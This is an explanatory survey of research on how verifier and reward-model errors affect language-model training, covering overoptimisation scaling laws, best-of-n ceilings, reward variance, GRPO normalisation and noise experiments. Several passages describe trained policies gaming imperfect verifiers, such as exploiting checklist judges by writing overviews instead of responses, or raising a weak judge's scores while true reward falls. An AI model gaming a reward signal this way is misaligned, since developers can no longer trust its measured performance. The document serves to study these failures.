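The coefficient b fell smoothly as verifier size increased, while the coefficient a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues interpret b as mostly the extremal effect, which would mean that larger verifiers are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. The regressional effect appears instead as a gap between a and the slope of the verifier reward.

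More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

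PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when plotted against verifier reward, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the verifier reward but made no measurable difference to the true reward, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy exploits a verifier's errors but doesn't help it find better answers.

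### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. A policy with a KL budget of K can then gain at most

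$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K in the formula reflects the limit on how far the policy can move, while the logarithm comes from the developers' limited information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this group gives an average reward. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The paper also constructs a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when both K and the amount of relevant data are large.

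The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to it. Beyond this budget, the bound levels off but doesn't fall. The paper's proof uses an ideal verifier that can't be overoptimised on average, because it scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Average true reward can fall only if the verifier departs from this ideal, for example by giving high scores to answers for which there is little evidence.

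In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The verifiers had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each verifier, the researchers found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. For the smallest verifier, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, though tests favored the square root for the two larger verifiers. The pattern held when simulated labeling noise changed a third of the labels.

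Adding data brought small returns because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. But the researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from having more comparisons and how much from having more varied prompts.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods can lead to overoptimisation even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with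 those in the dataset.

As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Under looser constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did the formula they had found for best-of-n, a parabola in d, which fitted about as well.

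DPO, IPO and SLiC each have an implicit reward model, because the change in an answer's log-probability during training acts as its reward. For DPO and SLiC, this reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers that are missing from the data. The training loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair change relative to each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by splitting its answers evenly between A and B, or by always answering C, which nobody has judged. In small simulations, all three methods moved substantial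 probability to answers missing from the data.

### The ceiling for accept-or-reject verifiers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no highest score, so best-of-n has to choose at random among the accepted answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance that the chosen answer is correct. Let p be the chance that one of the policy's answers is correct, τ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false positive rate. The verifier accepts an answer with probability s = τp + f(1−p), and with n independent samples the chance of success is

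$$S_n = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. It doesn't depend on n, so the product can't exceed it however large n gets. The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

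| Samples | This verifier, policy right 20% of the time | Perfect verifier | This verifier, policy right 2% of the time | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 66% | 89% | 11% | 18% |
| 100 | 69% | 100% | 16% | 87% |
| No limit | 69% | 100% | 16% | 100% |

The ceiling is easiest to calculate in odds. This verifier is nine times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or 69%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, or 16%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is accepted, but it doesn't multiply the odds again.

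Calculating the ceiling from a policy's average accuracy can also overstate it. Suppose the policy is right 38% of the time on half the prompts and 2% on the rest, which averages 20%. The ceilings are then 85% and 16%, which average 50%, well below the 69% calculated from the average accuracy. Accuracy does vary this much across real prompts. Iyengar reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems, yet almost never solved 44 of them. With enough samples, at least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right.

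Repeating the check to reduce false positives can lower the ceiling. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer in 90% of calls. Of the wrong answers, 12% are deceptive and fool the judge in 80% of calls, and it never accepts the rest. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the ceiling with one call per answer is 70%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts every correct answer but also every deceptive one, so the ceiling falls to 68%. In general, voting lowers the ceiling when it raises the false positive rate by a larger factor than it raises the acceptance rate for correct answers. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met this condition on one mathematics benchmark but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

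### Errors among the highest scores

A verifier that gives scores can become an accept-or-reject verifier with any threshold. Its ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) shows the trade-off, plotting the share of correct answers above the threshold, T, against the share of wrong answers above it, F. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single prompt, this curve and the policy's accuracy p fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n:

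$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1\big[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\big]^{n-1}dF$$

The term after the first 1 is the chance that a wrong answer wins. The expression in square brackets is the chance that another answer scores lower than a given wrong one, and all n − 1 others must score lower for that wrong answer to win.

When n is 2, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1−p)A, where A is the area under the curve. This area equals the verifier's pairwise accuracy, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. As n grows, only the very highest scores matter. If the curve starts at the origin with slope L, the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches Lp/(Lp + 1 − p). A slope of 9 with p = 20% gives the same 69% as before.

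Pairwise accuracy therefore determines the outcome when selecting between two samples, but not when selecting among many. The next table compares three invented verifiers, each with 90% pairwise accuracy, for a policy that is right 20% of the time.

| Verifier | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 33% | 66% | 69% |
| Ranks 80% of correct answers above everything else, and the rest at random | 33% | 83% | 100% |
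| Ranks 10% of wrong answers above all correct ones, but makes no other errors | 33% | 40% | 0% |

The third verifier leads to overoptimisation. Its accuracy peaks at 47% at n = 6, then falls as overrated wrong answers are selected more often. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, more samples can lower accuracy only if the ROC curve isn't concave, meaning that answers in some higher range of scores are correct less often than answers in a lower range.

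They also prove that accuracy at small n doesn't determine accuracy at large n. Even if accuracy is known exactly up to some n, it could still end up near 0% or 100% as n grows. The effect is milder in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters were equally good verifiers when there were few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

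The ceiling probably matters for training too. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the starting policy restricted to accepted answers as the penalty shrinks to zero. In that limit, the policy is right exactly as often as the starting policy's accepted answers are. Like Mroueh's solution, this result assumes ideal optimisation, so actual training may do better or worse.

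### Small average error and large regret

A small average error isn't reassuring by itself when the highest scores matter so much. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy falls only slightly short of the best one. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

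Both results can hold because a small average error still allows a large error on a rare answer. An average error of 0.001 could come from a single error of 10 points on an answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the test data. If that answer is bad and the error makes it the top-scoring one, a policy that maximises the score will always give it. If every possible answer made up at least 1% of the data, the same average error would limit any single error to 0.1 and the regret to 0.2. Language models have so many possible answers that most have a tiny probability, so the average error would have to be extremely small to guarantee low regret in this way.

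Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. In the example, if the starting policy gives the overrated answer as rarely as it occurs in the test data, a policy with a KL divergence of only 3.9 from it can give that answer half the time. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a larger divergence.

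## Why a more accurate verifier can be a worse teacher

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two answers' scores are. Suppose one verifier scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores the same answers 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy, and best-of-n picks the same answer with either one. But reinforcement learning usually also depends on the gaps between scores, which are 50 times as large with the second verifier.

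Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture these gaps with a quantity called reward variance. For a verifier V and a policy π, it is

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[V(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(V(y)-\bar V)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(V(y)-V(y'))^2\big]$$

where V̄ is the policy's average score and y and y′ are two independent answers to the same prompt. If the policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time, the variance is 0.000067 with the narrow verifier and 0.167 with the wide one, a ratio of 2,500.

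Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a policy gives the worst answer 98% of the time and the other two 1% each, the wide verifier's variance falls to 0.012, although its scores haven't changed. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers therefore can't measure reward variance.

### How low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues' argument starts from how a language model assigns probabilities. Each answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest policy, where every answer has its own logit, training on the average verifier reward pushes an answer's logit up at the rate

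$$\pi(y)\,\big(V(y)-\bar V\big)$$

With three equally likely answers, the best answer gets a push of 0.0033 from the narrow verifier and 0.167 from the wide one. When a verifier gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, all the pushes are tiny and the objective is almost flat.

Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly, because low reward variance also limits how fast the gradient changes. The policy therefore changes slowly, so it can't improve quickly by any measure, including the true reward. The minimum training time for a given improvement is proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes that minimum ten times as long. Because this is only a lower bound, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

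Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. A reward model can rank every answer correctly with scores that are arbitrarily close together, which can make training arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a reward model that misorders almost every pair, if that model scores one good answer far above the rest and the policy already gives that answer fairly often.

The best teacher therefore depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer and a low score to everything else. A policy learns quickly from the reward model that favors an answer it already gives, and learns almost nothing from the other.

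The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, and the results about fast learning also assume a separate logit for every answer. An obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by a constant, but Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. They point out that training estimates the gradient from samples, so larger scores also amplify the noise in the estimate.

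### Speed in the experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the policy's own answers and from an existing dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. They then put all the reward models on a common scale.

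| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
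| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. This matches the theory, but the perfectly accurate reward model is artificial, since it gave almost no signal on half the prompts.

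For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

The next table shows the Pearson correlation between each of three measures and the gain in true reward after the first epoch. The measure in the last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

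| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance alone was a good predictor in the main experiment but a much weaker one in the other three. In the third row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could do little to distinguish them. Each correlation also covers only six reward models, including the artificial one, which lowers the accuracy correlations because it is perfectly accurate but teaches slowly. The combined measure was the best predictor in every row, but it was still poor in the third.

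High variance in a verifier's scores doesn't help if the wrong answers score higher. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy. Training a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with it produced the largest gain in verifier reward (0.90) but the smallest in true reward (0.27).

### What GRPO cancels

GRPO is a hard case for this theory because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The three answers in the opening example, taken as a group, get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22 with both the narrow and the wide verifier, so the 2,500-fold difference in variance has no effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows the same cancellation in practice, in language-model agents trained with an extra reward for predicting their next observation. Changing the weight of this reward over a tenfold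 range produced no trend in its effective size, and training collapsed at every weight.

But variance can also be low because the policy rarely writes answers that differ in score, and GRPO only partly corrects for this. With 0/1 rewards and an acceptance rate of p, the push on the log-odds of acceptance is proportional to p(1−p) under ordinary policy gradient and to √(p(1−p)) under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The push is therefore 25 times weaker at 1% acceptance than at 50% under ordinary policy gradient, but only 5 times weaker under GRPO. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. This is plausible when the variance comes from a mixture of accepted and rejected answers, but not when it only reflects the scale of the scores.

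The division can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, true differences account for 98.5% of the wide verifier's variance but only 2.6% of the narrow one's, yet GRPO makes updates of the same size with both. In the paper's experiments with a noisy reward model, removing the division made the policy's answers better and more diverse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's GRPO update is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

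Noise of this size would also reduce the narrow verifier's pairwise accuracy on the three answers from 100% to about 57%. Under GRPO, then, a compressed range of scores does harm mostly by making the ranking less reliable, and an accuracy test on the policy's own answers could detect that.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with the four public reward models, using two answers per prompt. In a group of two, the advantages are equal and opposite whatever the gap between the scores, so only the order matters. These are the gains in true reward for Pythia-1B:

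| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Gain with RLOO | Gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain with both methods. Accuracy doesn't explain the results either, because two reward models with 70.0% accuracy produced very different gains under GRPO. With two Llama policies, the four reward models produced similar gains under GRPO (0.274 to 0.290 for one and 0.139 to 0.159 for the other). The researchers didn't run GRPO with their perfectly accurate, low-variance model. It would probably have produced about as large a gain as the true reward, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the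 rewards would undo the compression.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the scores before GRPO uses them. The method spreads a group's scores as widely as possible within fixed limits, keeping the average the same and never reversing the order of two answers. With limits of 0 and 1, for example, four equally likely answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would get 0, 0, 1 and 1. In experiments with Pythia and two reward models, the true reward rose faster than with ordinary GRPO.

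They attribute the improvement to higher variance, but GRPO normalises the variance in either case. The scores differ in their spacing instead. In the example, the advantages go from −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 to −1, −1, +1 and +1, so small differences between good answers no longer affect training, and answers near the middle affect it more. The experiment therefore shows that the spacing of scores matters under GRPO, even when their ranking stays the same.

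### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Low variance can also develop during training, even with a perfect verifier. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that starts with a 5% chance of giving the best answer, 50% of giving a mediocre one and 45% of giving a bad one. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, which average 0 when weighted by these probabilities. The push on the best answer's logit is therefore 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the push on the mediocre answer's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre answer is pushed eight times as hard because the policy gives it much more often, and the best answer at first becomes rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the reward variance is close to zero and training stalls.

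Suppose the verifier wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. The average falls to −0.9, so the best answer gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre one gets −0.05. The policy moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They use this mechanism to classify errors by their effect on the true reward.

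| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| An answer that isn't the best gets a wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Harmless: training makes the answer less likely anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless: it has little influence on training |
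| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The fourth row holds only for a limited amount of training, because the proof requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of the run. The last row depends on how the answers are related. If the mediocre and best answers have a lot in common, making the mediocre one less likely can also make the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it.

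The looser accuracy measure described earlier is based on the third row. Shang and colleagues based another measure on the fourth row, giving more weight to answers the policy is likely to write, but this didn't consistently improve the predictions. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the predictions were much worse and the correlations were negative. The classification explains how an error can help, but developers can't yet rely on it to choose a reward model.

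Its clearest practical use concerns partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One verifier gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the policy trained with partial credit could end up learning only that constraint. All-or-nothing scoring taught both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

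Variance alone can't explain these results. Suppose a task has two constraints, and a policy independently satisfies one 50% of the time and the other 5%. Partial credit then has about three times the variance of all-or-nothing scoring (0.074 versus 0.024), yet it can be the worse teacher because most of its variance comes from the easy constraint.

### Comparisons between different kinds of verifier

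Comparisons of real verifiers rarely isolate accuracy. xVerify (2025), a language model trained to check final answers against a reference, is a more accurate checker, but using it in training helped only slightly. One would expect a small benefit if the less accurate checker already judged most of the policy's answers correctly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked at the reasons behind judges' verdicts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched those of human annotators only about half as well. The researchers then trained a judge, rewarding it only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. Training a policy with this judge improved creative writing by 7% on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2. This comparison has the same limitation as Lai and colleagues' similar one, because the new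 judge was also more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone, by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that a checklist-based judge trained better policies than reward models that were more accurate on a benchmark. A language model writes a list of requirements for each instruction, and the judge scores answers against the list. Each requirement covers one aspect of quality and is as objective as possible, partly because false positives often do more harm in training than false negatives.

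The preference benchmark may have measured the wrong skill. It tests general judgments about which answer is better, while a checklist lists the requirements of a particular instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that the checklist judge's errors were helpful, or that its scores had higher variance. The checklists also had errors that the policy could exploit. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself.

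## Random verifier errors and whether they slow or cap learning

Random errors are the easiest verifier errors to analyse. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, an otherwise perfect checker might reverse one verdict in ten at random. Few real verifiers make only random errors, but researchers can easily add them to a reliable verifier to test whether they only slow learning or also limit how good the policy can become.

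Two numbers describe such a verifier completely: the share of correct answers it accepts, τ, and its false positive rate, f. Youden's J combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} = \tau - f$$

W. J. Youden proposed this index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Unlike accuracy, J doesn't depend on how often the policy is right. If a policy gets 10% of its answers right, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0.

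### Repeated training on accepted answers

The effect of even a small J can compound over many rounds of training. Suppose developers fine-tune a policy on its accepted answers until it exactly reproduces the distribution of those answers, then sample new answers, check them and train again. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by τ/f. The table shows the results for a policy that starts with 20% of its answers correct.

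| Rounds of training | Accepts 90% of correct, 10% of wrong (J = 0.8) | Accepts 60% of correct, 50% of wrong (J = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% |
| 2 | 95% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The better verifier multiplies the odds by 9 each round, and the policy passes 90% in two rounds. The worse one multiplies them by only 1.2, and the policy still passes 90%, but it needs 20 rounds.

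With the better verifier, retraining gets past best-of-n's 69% ceiling because the verifier checks the answers again each round and makes new errors. If it made the same errors every time, it would accept everything in the second round that it had accepted in the first, and the policy would stay at 69%.

J doesn't determine how fast this procedure works. A verifier that accepts 11% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.1, but it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 11. It also discards most of the correct answers, so developers have to sample many more answers.

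### The advantage gap under GRPO

J matters more directly in GRPO, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The verifier's acceptance rate, s = τp + f(1−p), can then be written as f + Jp. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(s(1−s)). The average reward is τ for a correct answer and f for a wrong one. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses are close to s and σ, so the expected advantages are

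$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\tau - s}{\sigma} = \frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{f - s}{\sigma} = -\frac{Jp}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of J/σ. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the gap is 2.50 with a perfect verifier, 1.82 with the verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and 0.20 with the verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones.

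The gap determines how fast the policy improves. In the simplest case, the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong answer, and training with learning rate η changes p at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

One factor of p(1−p) reflects the weak signal from a policy that nearly always gives the same answer, and the other converts a change in the logit into a change in probability. Every term except J is positive, so the policy improves if J is positive, stays where it is on average if J is 0, and gets worse if J is negative.

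The same rule holds when there are many correct and many wrong answers, though a positive J then also makes the policy concentrate on whichever correct answer was most common at the start. Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, errors change how quickly the policy reaches full accuracy but not whether it does.

### Random errors in Python problems

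To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the problems' test results as ground truth and flipped verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. They used no KL penalty and trained each policy for 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems. The starting policy solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

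| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. However, the fall at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation suggests, since a J that close to zero should change the policy slowly. This is possibly because the failing policy wrote longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to answers over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

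The experiment provides less support for the claim about the final result. The policies trained with noise finished 2 to 6 points below the one trained with a perfect verifier, but they were still improving, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

### Flipped rewards in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a smaller loss from heavy noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They flipped rewards by question, so a flip applied to all of the policy's answers to that question. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of the rewards flipped. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, training collapsed.

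Flipping 40% of rewards leaves a J of 0.2, so the policy should still learn. Lv and colleagues offer another explanation, that many wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they ignored correctness and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space.

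The noise result therefore shows little about tolerance for verifier errors, because most of the rise from 5% didn't require the verifier to be right. Checking answers correctly raised the peak only 5.6 points above what the phrases alone produced, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points.

The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B learned less than the Qwen models from correct rewards and tolerated less noise. Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise is mainly a property of models that already reason well.

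In an experiment on open-ended questions, where the reward models' errors were not random, a policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, but a 65% accurate model produced a much worse policy.

### Four kinds of noise with the same error rate

The same error rate can have different effects depending on which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, giving a grid of 48 test results, and the researchers flipped an average of 10% of the results in four different ways. The table shows the final reward on 90 validation problems, measured without noise.

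| What the noise flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all 16 answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One answer, on all three tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| Starting policy | 0.487 | 0.609 |

Noise that affected each answer separately lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while noise shared by the whole group lowered them by at most 1.5. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

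Flipping the whole grid turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times its correct value, so a 10% chance of flipping leaves 80% of the signal. If all 16 answers are equally good, they still get equal rewards after the flip, so the group correctly has no effect on training.

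Flipping each answer's verdict separately creates false differences between equally good answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group pass every test and the noise flips two of the verdicts. GRPO then gives those two answers an advantage of −2.65 and the other 14 an advantage of +0.38. With a 10% chance of flipping each verdict, at least one flip occurs in 81% of such groups. These false differences cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that flipping verdicts separately would only slow training and have little effect on the final result.

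### How much noise the policies tolerated

Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-grid noise for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. The next table shows the average of two evaluations late in training.

| Noise rate | Average reward | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
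| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The September 2026 revision of the paper explicitly avoids claiming that this result proves verifiers can be wrong 20% of the time with almost no harm to the trained model. The confidence intervals at 20% noise include a loss of almost 3 points, and they cover only variation between training runs, not between sets of problems. The noise is also redrawn each time a prompt comes up, so the experiment leaves out errors that a verifier repeats.

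Some of the improvement may come from formatting. Answers without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of −0.25, which the noise never changed. Many early answers reached the length limit before getting to the code, so the policy could raise its reward just by finishing. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this effect from better programming.

They found similar tolerance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The best score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise. But each setting had only one run, and there was little improvement for noise to disrupt because the starting policy already scored 0.540.

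### Two model judges

The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Qwen3 8B reached a peak reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, Qwen3 8B's reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

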